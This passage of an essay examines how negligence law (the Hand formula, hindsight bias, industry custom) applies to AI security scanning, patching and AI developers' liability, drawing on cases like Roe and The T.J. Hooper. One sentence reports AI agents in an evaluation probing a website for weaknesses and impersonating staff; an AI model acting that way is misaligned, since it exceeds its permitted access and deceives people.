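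The customers would do better to name a smaller precaution. Suppose that scanning only the third of the code that faces the internet costs a third as much, about $77,000, and achieves four-fifths of the reduction in expected loss, worth $160,000. The formula would require this smaller scan because it costs less than half of what it saves. It would not require scanning the rest, which would cost about $153,000 more and reduce the expected loss by only another $40,000. The customers would still have to show that the thieves came in through code that the smaller scan would have covered.

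They cannot reduce the burden further by counting only the cost of repairing the one flaw that the thieves used, because nobody knew before the theft which flaw that would be. In *Adams v. Bullock* (1919), which Grady describes, a boy on a railway bridge in Dunkirk, New York, was swinging an eight-foot wire when it touched a trolley line below and burned him. The jury found for the boy, but Judge Cardozo reversed the verdict. The accident could as easily have happened anywhere else along the route, so the relevant cost was the cost of guarding the whole line.

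### How fast the price is falling

The 13-fold fall is an estimate from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which the research group Epoch AI published in September. Roodman and Bye worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. None of them measures the cost of finding a flaw in software, and the estimate leaves out the wages of the people who check the results.

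The price also fell at different rates for different tasks, 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. For any given level of performance, it fell about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and its benchmarks include software engineering. In the example, leaving out the extra $50,000, a 10-fold fall brings the total to $198,000 and the scan just passes, while a five-fold fall leaves it at $276,000 and the scan fails. An expert witness who chose the wrong benchmark could reverse the result. These estimates cover the price this year of matching last year's ability, but the price of running the newest models has been rising. A claimant who argues that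 the firm should have used the best model available therefore cannot rely on them.

If the price fell steadily at the 13-fold rate, the total in the example would drop below $200,000 in the eleventh month. A court could then reach different conclusions about negligence for a theft in January and one in December, even though the firm behaved the same way throughout. A court would hardly expect a retailer to redo the calculation every week. Reviewing it once a year is probably enough, unless something like Anthropic's April announcement happens in between.

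### Whether the firm could really have done it

A precaution may satisfy the formula even if the firm could not feasibly have taken it. A developer's demonstration usually proves only that the precaution was technically possible, which is one part of feasibility.

Technical possibility does matter. In Adams, Cardozo contrasted electric light wires, which a company could insulate, with trolley wires, which had to stay bare because the trolleys drew their power from them. He wrote that even a remote chance of harm might be evidence of negligence if it was needless, and that "facility of protection may impose a duty to protect". A claimant could fairly apply that line to AI scanning once scanning has become easy.

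Whether the defendant had access to the model is a separate question, as the restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview showed. The model's cost is meaningless in the formula until the defendant could have bought access.

The firm also needs people with the skill to use the tool. In the English case *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), ice sealed the plugs on a new system of fire hydrants during an exceptionally cold winter, and the water flooded a house. Clearing the ice would have cost almost nothing, but the court found no negligence because the company's employees had no practical way of knowing that the ice mattered. Grady notes that a hydraulic engineer would have known, but that the court did not hold the employees to that standard. A small shop with a list of 200 suspected flaws is in much the same position, though a large retailer that employs security engineers is not.

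A tool that succeeds in a demonstration may be unreliable in daily use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from November 2026 in which six models attempted research tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities. This is only indirect evidence about security scans. A claimant would want records of how the tool performed in ordinary companies, including how often it missed something.

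Finally, the tool may create new risks. The same list includes a November 2026 report on three incidents that October, in which AI agents in another company's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. The agents reached no private data. A retailer that gives an agent broad access to its systems takes on some risk of this kind.

Courts have occasionally counted the risks a precaution would create against it. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), a power line broke in a storm and fell across a telephone wire, and the noise injured a woman who was on the phone. She argued that the power company should have insulated its lines or hung wire baskets beneath them. The New Hampshire Supreme Court rejected both ideas because either one would have kept a broken line live and made it more likely to electrocute someone in the street.

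Perry thinks courts should do this much more often. He imagines a bus driver who could slow down, at a cost of $50, to spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm. The usual test requires the driver to slow down. But the passengers are doctors and nurses on their way to a hospital, and the delay would cost patients $480. Slowing down would therefore cost $530 in total, more than the $500 it saves. Judge Posner made the same point in 1999, writing that a precaution's tendency to cause another type of accident is "properly regarded as a cost of the precaution". According to Perry, very few judges have acted on it.

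This matters for automatic patching. If a bad patch takes down the retailer's website, the retailer's own loss clearly belongs in the burden. If a hospital's bad patch stops a ventilator, a court following the traditional test might leave out the patient's injury. Perry would include it if the hospital could reasonably have foreseen it.

### Why better tools can bring more claims

Grady argued in 1988 that safety technology can increase the number of negligence claims, and De Mot and Depoorter (2010) modeled his argument mathematically in *Technology & Torts*.

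Grady distinguished durable precautions, which a firm buys once and which keep working, from nondurable ones, which somebody has to repeat. A fence is a durable precaution, and checking it for holes is a nondurable one. New equipment tends to be durable but to create many nondurable tasks. A dialysis machine lasts for years, but staff have to connect each patient properly, test the machine and monitor the treatment. Before these machines existed, the family of a patient who died of kidney failure usually had nobody to blame, but now they can blame anyone who forgot a check.

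De Mot and Depoorter give the example of a nurse who must use a machine correctly 500 times a year. Training that costs $5,000 a year makes the nurse 99 percent reliable, and training that costs $25,000 makes the nurse perfect. Using the machine correctly costs $100 each time, and each lapse has a 2 percent chance of causing $100,000 of harm. The expected total is $64,500 a year with the cheaper training and $75,000 with the better training, so it makes sense to choose the cheaper training and accept about five lapses a year. A lapse will injure someone about once in ten years, and a court may well find that lapse negligent even though the choice of training was sensible.

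An AI scanner fits this pattern closely. The company installs it once, but somebody then has to read, check and act on its warnings. The radio sets that the tugboats lacked in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) would likewise have been useless unless somebody listened to them. A company that handles 99 percent of 10,000 warnings correctly still mishandles 100. If thieves exploit a flaw identified in one of those 100, the customers' lawyer will have a dated record showing that the company knew about it. Equifax had a similar problem without AI, because it had circulated the warning about its unpatched software.

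Cooter and Porat, in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, object that reasonable people sometimes lapse, so a lapse is not necessarily negligence. They argue that liability for reasonable lapses distorts how much care people take and which activities they choose. American juries seem somewhat sympathetic to this view. Grady cites cases in which juries forgave surgeons who left sponges inside patients, and the appeal courts let the verdicts stand. But other juries may punish the same mistake, and judges seldom stop them.

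Judges do sometimes protect a defendant with a good safety system. A Georgia nightclub searched every customer for weapons in two stages but missed one weapon, which a customer then used to attack another customer. The court ruled for the club, and Grady comments that the opposite rule would punish investment in safety. A company that missed one warning in a well-run scanning programme could cite this case.

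AI might also take over the repetitive work. De Mot and Depoorter predict that awards will grow whenever technology cannot replace nondurable precautions with durable ones. A system that installs and tests patches without human help would be a durable replacement, at least for routine updates, although somebody would still have to check that it was running. De Mot and Depoorter add that safer technology may make each accident less serious, so fewer injuries would be worth the cost of a lawsuit. They therefore leave open whether new technology increases litigation overall.

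### Objections to the formula

In real cases hardly anyone knows P. No retailer can say that its chance of a serious breach is 3 percent, let alone that a new tool would cut it to 2, and experts' estimates after a theft are open to hindsight bias. But a court rarely needs the exact figure. In the example, where the full burden is $230,000, the scan is worth buying if it lowers the yearly risk by more than 1.15 percentage points, so the court only has to decide whether the reduction exceeded that. If the credible estimates run from half a point to two points, the formula cannot settle the matter, and a claimant who cannot show that the higher figures are more likely should lose.

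L may also be impossible to price. Some philosophers object to any calculation that weighs a human life against the cost of a precaution. Grady answers that people make such trade-offs whenever they do something risky. Someone who drives at 75 miles an hour to save time accepts a slightly higher chance of killing somebody, and an actuary could calculate the value this places on a life. In his view, courts only check whether such private valuations are reasonable. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can price a life, but the person who dies is often not the driver who saved the time.

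Grady's answer is less helpful with catastrophes. Suppose a developer's model might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The formula justifies spending up to $1 million to remove a one-in-a-million chance of that disaster, and up to $100 million if the chance is one in ten thousand. We can't reliably tell those two chances apart with the evidence available today. A developer that skipped a very cheap precaution is still negligent under the formula, but the formula gives little guidance on expensive ones. And a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough.

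Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, also criticises the formula for, among other things, being unfair to victims. In year one of the example, the firm may lawfully skip the scan and save $900,000. Its customers carry the extra risk and get no compensation if the theft happens, although they had no say in the decision. *The Gun and the Paperweight* cites a related objection by the legal scholar Gregory Keating, who writes that cost-benefit analysis treats harms and benefits as symmetrical, which is "at odds with our ordinary intuitions and our law". Keating would have courts require somewhat more precaution than the formula does.

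Strict liability, under which the firm pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, would compensate more of these customers. But Perry warns that strict liability handles harmful precautions even worse than negligence does. A bus driver who had to pay for every injured pedestrian would slow down to save $500 in expected damages, even though the delay would harm the patients waiting at the hospital.

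## Judging the risk as it looked before the harm

The probability in the Hand formula is the one a reasonable person could have estimated before the accident. The best-known English statement of this rule comes from *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a Court of Appeal case about two men who had minor operations in 1947. The anaesthetist gave each man a spinal injection that left him permanently paralysed from the waist down.

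The anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules. The hospital had started storing them in phenol, a disinfectant, because germs on the outside of an ampoule could infect the needle. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped into two of the ampoules through cracks too fine to see. Graham knew that phenol would be very dangerous in the spine, and he checked every ampoule for cracks. But in 1947 neither he nor most competent anaesthetists knew that phenol could get in through an invisible crack.

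Some hospitals dyed their phenol a deep colour, which would have exposed the leak. Lord Justice Somervell remarked that Graham could have taken this precaution by saying one sentence to a nurse. American publications had mentioned colouring the liquid, but the only British paper on the storage method that anyone could trace had not recommended a deep dye, and Graham had never heard of it. The men lost. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." Even a precaution that takes almost no effort is not required if a reasonable person would see no danger for it to reduce.

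In 1951 a leading textbook warned doctors never to store ampoules in this way. Denning said that a hospital that ignored the warning could not complain if a court found it negligent, so the textbook helps to date when the precaution became necessary. But the danger had first come to light through the injuries to these two men. The rule is hard on the first victims of any new hazard. Denning defended it by arguing that doctors who were liable for every mishap would think more of their own safety than of their patients'.

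A retailer is in much the same position as Graham if it is hit by the first theft to use a new AI technique, but not if it is hit by the fiftieth.

### How knowing the outcome changes people's estimates

To apply *Roe*, a judge or juror has to set aside the fact that the accident happened. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) tested whether people can do this. Israeli students read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group got no ending, and each of four others got a different ending, presented as true. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

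Students who were given no ending put the British chance of victory at 34 percent on average, and students who had read that the British won put it at 57 percent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, an ending seemed more likely to people who had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after early defeats.

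In another experiment, Fischhoff had 80 students read an ending and told them to answer as if they did not know it. The gap shrank only to 9.2 points. He then asked 94 students to guess how other students, who had not known the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending overestimated by 8.7 points how likely the others had thought it. A juror's task is closest to this last one, because a juror has to work out what somebody else could have foreseen.

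FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, testing 890 people and finding a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), is so similar in design to Seda's study that it may be an earlier report of the same data. The bias is probably real, but it may be weak when people read about remote events that do not move them. Lawsuits are about injuries, and experiments with legal cases have found larger effects.

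### The Duluth flood experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based their experiment on the Hand formula. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or a loose boat could block the river under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator on duty through the winter could prevent a flood by raising the bridge, at a cost of $100,000 a year. A flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the formula required an operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

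Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, while the city was still deciding. Others heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. In one version of the trial, the judge warned that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked the students to think of other ways events could have turned out.

| Version | Students who thought the operator was necessary |
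|---|---|
| Hearing before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial after the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Trial with the judge's warning | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

A majority at the trial found the city liable for a choice that three-quarters of the students at the hearing would have made. On the weather evidence, those students probably had the better answer. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 percent, and a flood also required something to block the bridge. But five years is a small number to estimate from, and an engineer for the city had recommended considering an operator.

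The students decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. Nobody told them that the claimant had the burden of proof, an instruction that might have helped the city. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. But the students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which suggests that the outcome changed their view of the risk and not just their sympathies.

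In England a judge usually decides breach alone, so it matters whether judges are less prone to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that earlier studies of judges were few and inconsistent, and summarises an experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016). They gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case, with or without its outcome. Judges who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable, and so found negligence more often. These judges were young, about 31 on average, and a criminal case differs from a claim over a data breach. Still, the study gives less reason to hope that training or careful thought will remove the bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that the bias comes from deliberate effort to explain why something happened, which a judge has to do when writing a reasoned judgment.

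### When the outcome is real evidence

Revising an estimate after an accident is sometimes reasonable. Fischhoff accepted that someone who had seen several similar wars could properly learn from the result of another. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for deciding in a "scattershot fashion" whether an outcome may count as evidence about the earlier decision.

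Suppose a retailer's security was either good, with a 1 percent yearly chance of theft, or bad, with a 10 percent chance, and we think the two equally likely. We would then estimate the risk at 5.5 percent. If a theft happens, bad security becomes ten times as likely as good, and our estimate should rise to about 9.2 percent.

This is an estimate of the actual risk, whereas under *Roe* the question is what the defendant could have known about it. The theft is useful evidence against the retailer if a routine audit would have revealed the bad security, but it should make no difference to breach if no reasonable audit would have revealed it.

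When people compare two cases directly, most seem to accept that a bad outcome doesn't make the earlier decision more negligent. Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, wrote a story about a strawberry farmer who spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. In one version nothing happens, and in the other a flood kills a worker and two children. People who read only one version rated the farmer 0.61 standard deviations more negligent if the flood came. When another group read both versions side by side, the difference fell to 0.26, and about four-fifths of them gave both farmers the same negligence rating. Jurors can't make this comparison, because they only see the case in which the harm happened.

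### Hearing breach before injury, and instructing jurors

A court could split the trial and have the jury decide whether the defendant breached its duty of care before it hears about the injuries. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier research suggesting that split trials may reduce findings of liability. But even a jury that knows nothing of the injuries will know from the existence of a trial that something went wrong. In 1995, Kamin and Rachlinski knew of no court that had split a trial to hide the outcome itself. A judge in a data-breach case could more easily withhold the number of victims and what they suffered, which would at least keep the size of the loss from affecting the jury's view of how likely it was.

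Kneer and Skoczen similarly asked people to estimate the chance of a flood before learning whether one came. The outcome shifted judgments of negligence by 0.46 standard deviations with the earlier estimate and 0.61 without it, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

Warning jurors about hindsight bias is cheaper but works badly. In the Duluth experiment, the judge's warning changed the share of participants who found liability by less than two percentage points. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct past perspectives might.

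Showing people a specific alternative seems more promising. In an experiment with 321 people, Kneer and Skoczen described both possible outcomes before saying which had happened. The outcome's effect on judgments of negligence fell from 0.60 standard deviations to 0.12, which was no longer significant. The Duluth students had to imagine alternatives themselves, and some may not have done so. A defence lawyer could use Kneer and Skoczen's method by describing in detail how the same week would have gone if the thieves had picked another retailer. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest making jurors write alternative outcomes on the verdict form, but they did not test this.

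### Rebuilding the past from dated documents

The best remedy that Kneer and Skoczen tested was to have an expert state the probability of harm as it stood before the event. Courts already use experts in a similar way. In *Roe*, the trial judge relied on anaesthetists' evidence and the textbook's date to establish what a competent anaesthetist would have known in 1947.

Hindsight can also bias an expert who knows about the accident. Oeberst and Goeckenjan therefore suggest that experts in medical cases write a "blind" report, based only on the information the defendant had at the time. They concede that this would be impossible for a famous case. Any security expert would recognise the Equifax case from its file, for example.

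A blind report would suit a less famous company with thousands of software warnings. The expert could receive every warning in the company's queue on 1 June, in the original order, and mark what needed attention first. If several experts overlooked the flaw that the thieves later used, the company's failure to pick it out would look much more reasonable. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Claimants would prefer to show the jury only the warning about that flaw.

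Dated documents are also more reliable than witnesses' memories. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and his colleague Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes of the trips were. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the things they believed had happened. A security manager who testifies that "we all knew this was coming" may likewise be sincere but wrong, so an email from the week in question is much better evidence.

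### Repairs made after the accident

In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 also bars claimants from using safety measures taken after the harm to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, a company might delay repairs for fear that a jury would treat them as an admission of fault.

The exception to the rule that matters most here lets a judge admit the later measure to show that the precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes this. Suppose the retailer buys an AI scanning tool two weeks after the theft. If its lawyers argue that no firm like it could have run such a scan, the customers can ask to show the jury the receipt. But if the lawyers concede that a scan was possible and argue only that it was not worth the cost, they have a good chance of keeping the receipt out. They then have to win the argument over whether the risk justified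 the expense.

Even when a judge admits the receipt, it proves only that the retailer could buy the tool on the day of the purchase. With older technology, a gap of a few months between the accident and the repair rarely mattered. But access to Anthropic's strongest models changed several times between April and October 2026, so a purchase in September is weak evidence of what the retailer could have bought in June.

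Rule 407 can't remove hindsight bias, because the jury still knows about the theft. Companies that expect biased courts may protect themselves by taking too much care. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) use a mathematical model to reach this conclusion about auditors in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*. They also find that capping damages, or holding auditors liable only for gross negligence, generally does not fix the problem. A retailer that expects a biased court might install every patch within an hour of its release, including faulty ones that take its website down.

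### Whether an AI advance was a surprise

A company that did not prepare for a new AI ability will often say that nobody saw it coming. Todd (2026) provides good support for this defence in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

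Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI had found to one of the Millennium problems. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 percent by September.

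A retailer's lawyers would want an example closer to hacking than mathematics is, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides one. The median forecasts for most of its benchmarks were close, but the forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. If people who follow AI for a living or as a serious hobby underestimated this progress, a court can hardly expect a retailer to have predicted it. The court in *Roe* applied the same reasoning when it excused Graham for not knowing about a danger his profession had not yet recognised.

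The record of forecasts that underestimated AI progress helps claimants in later cases. Once that record is widely known, a reasonable company should allow for faster progress than the typical forecast predicts. A retailer that argues in 2027 that experts had told it it had two more years would have to explain why it still trusted them after 2026.

The retailer could reply that frequent surprises give people reason to expect more trouble but do not make any particular trouble foreseeable. Graham knew that medicine was full of unknown dangers and that phenol leaking through a crack could be disastrous, yet the court did not expect him to guess that a crack might be invisible.

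Both arguments seem right to me within limits, and which one should win depends on the precaution the company missed. A record of surprises is a good reason to take precautions that work against many kinds of attack, such as installing patches faster or dividing up a network, but a poor reason to blame a company for lacking a defence against a specific technique that nobody had described.

The date of the decision matters too. Todd published in October 2026, so no one could have read his article in 2025. He writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025. A company deserves more leniency for a plan it made in March 2025 than for one it made in December 2026.

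Claimants should not assume that the boldest forecast is always the reasonable one. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted extremely rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. Todd found that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

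Good forecasts have also become easy to buy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Hiring a team of human superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Claimants may soon argue that a large company should have asked one of these systems, and that the law should treat the company as knowing the answer. However, Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the unsolved challenges, and a company deciding on a precaution needs a conditional forecast, such as how likely a theft is if it installs a patch today compared with a month from now.

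### Judging by hindsight on purpose

Some product liability cases deliberately depart from *Roe*. Ben-Shahar, in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, observes that courts often judge a product's design with information gained only from the product's use, although the law on this is unsettled. Often this information was not scientifically available when the product was made. The asbestos cases are a prominent example.

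The economic case for doing this is that it can give makers a reason to look for dangers. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI product has a hidden flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. A $1 million test would find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $2 million. Finding the flaw would therefore save $48 million. At a 10 percent chance, that is an average saving of $4.8 million, so the $1 million test is a good investment for society.

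Under ordinary negligence, the developer is liable for skipping the test only if claimants can prove that a reasonable developer would have run it. Claimants will probably fail to prove this if nobody outside the company knows that such a test is possible, and the developer saves $1 million by not running it. Under a hindsight rule, the court would judge the product as if the developer had known about the flaw. The developer would then expect to pay $5 million in damages on average, so it would run the test.

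Ben-Shahar (2005) also criticizes existing law, arguing that it weakens makers' incentive to learn about the risks of products already in use. The paper opens with Vioxx, a drug that Merck withdrew after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and a newspaper's prediction that lawsuits would follow. A maker that studies its product after the sale may discover a danger and create the best evidence against itself. AI developers have the same reason to avoid looking for risks when they decide how closely to monitor a released model.

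A hindsight rule also punishes makers for what they could not have known. If no test could have found the flaw in the example, the developer would expect to pay the same $5 million whatever it did. The rule would compensate victims, but it would not make the product safer, and it might keep a useful product off the market. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2017) defends negligence over strict liability for situations in which people have not imagined a risk, such as a new technology or a new disease. Denning's worry about stifling initiative also applies here.

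I find the objection persuasive for dangers that nobody could have discovered, but much weaker for dangers that the developer chose not to investigate. European product law makes a similar distinction in its development-risk defence. Negligence law can achieve much of what the hindsight rule is meant to achieve by treating the skipped test as the precaution the developer failed to take. For this to work, claimants need access to the developer's internal records, which may be the only evidence that anyone had thought of the test.

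## Weighing industry custom, published standards and statutes

A developer accused of skipping a safety test may reply that its competitors skipped it too. A retailer that took a month to install a patch may say that other retailers are no faster. Both are relying on industry custom, or what firms in a trade usually do. The leading American case on this defence concerns two tugs without working radios.

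### The T.J. Hooper

On 7 March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three coal barges north. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the last shelter before New York. The next day a gale caught them near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both barges sank after the tugs had rescued their crews. The owners of the coal sued the barge company and the tug company, and the barge company also sued the tug company.

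Four other tugs had left on the same afternoon, each with three loaded barges, and all four had sheltered behind the breakwater. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, three of their captains explained why to the trial judge, Coxe. Each had received a radio weather report on 8 March that forecast stronger winds from the east. Two were also influenced by seeing other tugs go in. Coxe found that none of these tugs would have stopped without the radio reports. The barometer and the sky had given no clear warning, so the negligence claim against the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* depended on whether they should have had working radios.

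Both tugs had radios, but the *Hooper*'s belonged to its captain and was usually out of order, and the captain of the *Montrose* had a home-made set that did not work properly. Both captains admitted at trial that they would probably have sheltered if they had heard the reports.

A captain testifying for the tugs said that 90 percent of coastwise tugs carried radios and that he considered a radio necessary. Coxe found that the use of radio amounted "almost to a universal practice" and held that the tug company had a duty to supply effective sets. On his view of the facts, the company lost because it had fallen short of its trade's custom.

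In 1932 the Second Circuit upheld the result, but Judge Learned Hand's opinion, reprinted in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), describes the trade differently. Hand wrote that only one company equipped its tugs with radios, while the rest relied on whatever their crews brought aboard. He pointed out that a suitable set cost little, was reasonably reliable and gave captains two forecasts a day that they could get in no other way. A tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre, so it needed the warning more than most ships.

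Hand held that the trade's general failure to adopt radios was not a complete defense. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must in the end decide what is required.

Hand did not need to go that far to decide the case. He added that there was no custom at all, since some tugs had radios and some did not. When some firms had thought a device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". *Hooper* is therefore strong authority against a firm that lags behind part of its trade, but weaker authority against a firm that omits a precaution nobody takes. Strictly, the case was about whether the tugs were seaworthy, although later courts have often applied it to ordinary negligence.

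The two judges were partly counting different things, since Coxe counted tugs that carried a radio and Hand counted owners who supplied one. The same difficulty could arise with AI if security engineers at most retailers checked suspicious code with an AI model through their personal accounts, but only one retailer had bought a scanning service. The practice would be nearly universal by Coxe's method but almost nonexistent by Hand's. The engineers' habit would be good evidence that the tool is useful and affordable, but poor evidence that a company could easily run it across all its systems and act on the results.

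### Custom as evidence

Hand cited *Texas and Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903), in which a railway ordered a brakeman onto the icy roofs of freight cars. The engine jerked the cars, and he caught his trousers on a projecting nail and fell between two of them. The railway argued that it had moved the cars in the usual way. Justice Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court, accepted that usual practice may be evidence of what ought to be done, but said that what ought to be done "is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence", whether or not people usually meet it.

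Under section 13 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, quoted in a textbook on Open Casebook, following a custom is likewise evidence that a defendant was not negligent but does not prevent a finding of negligence.

Custom can also help a claimant. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) discusses *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), in which a tenant was hurt by a shower door made of ordinary glass. New York's highest court allowed evidence that landlords commonly used shatterproof glass, because it helped the jury decide what reasonable care required. A retailer's customers could use evidence of other retailers' patching times in the same way. That evidence would also show that faster patching was feasible, at least for retailers of a similar size.

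English judges are somewhat more lenient toward a defendant who follows industry custom, since the *Stokes* test usually protects an employer who follows a general practice that has long been used without mishap. An AI company would struggle to show that any of its practices has such a record.

### Epstein's case for following custom

The legal scholar Richard Epstein (1992) argued in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* that courts should defer to custom more than Hand did, treating it as the standard of care where the parties had dealt with each other by agreement. Tug and barge companies did business repeatedly and knew the risks. If a radio was worth its price, barge companies could have paid more for tugs that carried one, and the practice would have spread. A judge who sees one sunken barge is less likely to weigh a radio's cost against its benefit correctly than a trade that has made thousands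 of voyages. The research on hindsight bias somewhat strengthens this argument.

Epstein also criticised Hand's account of the law and the facts. Earlier courts had often treated custom as decisive, and Hand admitted that his own court had "given some currency" to that idea. Hand also passed over Coxe's finding that nearly every tug had a radio. If Coxe was right, Hand could have found the tugs at fault even while deferring completely to custom.

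Hand did have older authority on his side, including *Behymer* and decisions from the nineteenth century, so the history is mixed. The stronger reply to Epstein is that the people who get hurt may be unable to bargain for more care. A retailer's customers deal with it by agreement, but they can't see how quickly it installs patches and so can't pay extra for speed. Many of the consumers in the Equifax case had never chosen to deal with Equifax. Competition gives a trade little reason to improve a lax practice that harms strangers, and Epstein never meant his argument to cover them.

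Hurwitz and Lu add that custom has authority because it records what a trade has learned over time, and a new technology has little such record. On both grounds, the current practices of AI developers deserve less deference than those of an old trade whose customers understand the risks. In *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, Epstein later accepted some of another scholar's criticisms of using custom in copyright cases, but still defended it for a wide range of tort and contract disputes.

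Solomon, whose position lies between Hand's and Epstein's, doubts that juries are especially good at identifying social norms and proposes presumptions in favour of statutes, custom and the market. Under such a rule, a retailer that patched at the usual speed would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. The customers would have to give a specific reason why that speed was no longer good enough, such as evidence that AI had cut the time thieves needed from weeks to hours.

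### How custom can distort the use of new technology

Even if custom is only evidence, firms change what they do because they know a court will look at it. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, describes how this raises the standard of care in medicine. Doctors do not know exactly how much care the law requires, so cautious ones do more than they have to. Courts decide what is reasonable partly by looking at what doctors do, so the extra care eventually becomes required, and cautious doctors have to do still more to feel safe.

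The early history of X-rays shows how this can begin. Courts started admitting X-ray images in the 1890s. Hurwitz and Lu cite advice from soon afterwards that surgeons should take them in all difficult cases, even if mainly for their own protection. X-rays then became standard practice, but they were also very useful, so the feedback did not necessarily produce a bad standard.

Suppose reasonable care requires retailers to install patches for serious security flaws within 14 days. Their lawyers advise 10 days, to be safe. A few years later an expert truthfully testifies that most retailers take 10 days, so the lawyers start advising seven. Nobody has asked whether the extra speed is justified. Faster patching may well be justified if thieves have also become faster, but at some point retailers will be installing patches that nobody has tested.

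A judge can stop this by applying the Hand formula to the extra speed. Gibson's argument is therefore strongest where the law gives custom the most weight, as it traditionally has in claims against professionals. It is weaker in claims against retailers and AI developers.

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and innovation* that reliance on custom puts innovators at a disadvantage and favours those who copy conventional technology. For example, one retailer might have staff install patches over two weeks, as its competitors do, while another uses an AI agent that installs them in an hour. If each has a failure that harms its customers, the conventional retailer can call an expert to testify that its method is customary, but the other can't, even if its method causes less harm overall.

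The innovator can show the jury its test results, and if its method prevents most thefts, it will face fewer claims. Under Hand's reasoning, it may also benefit later, because its success could make competitors without such a system look careless. But the firm has to survive the early lawsuits first, and a cautious general counsel may prefer not to try the new method.

These two effects can occur together. A firm worried about liability may take too many familiar precautions and too few new ones, for example by hiring ten more people to read security warnings when an AI model would read them better.

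### What published standards have proved in court

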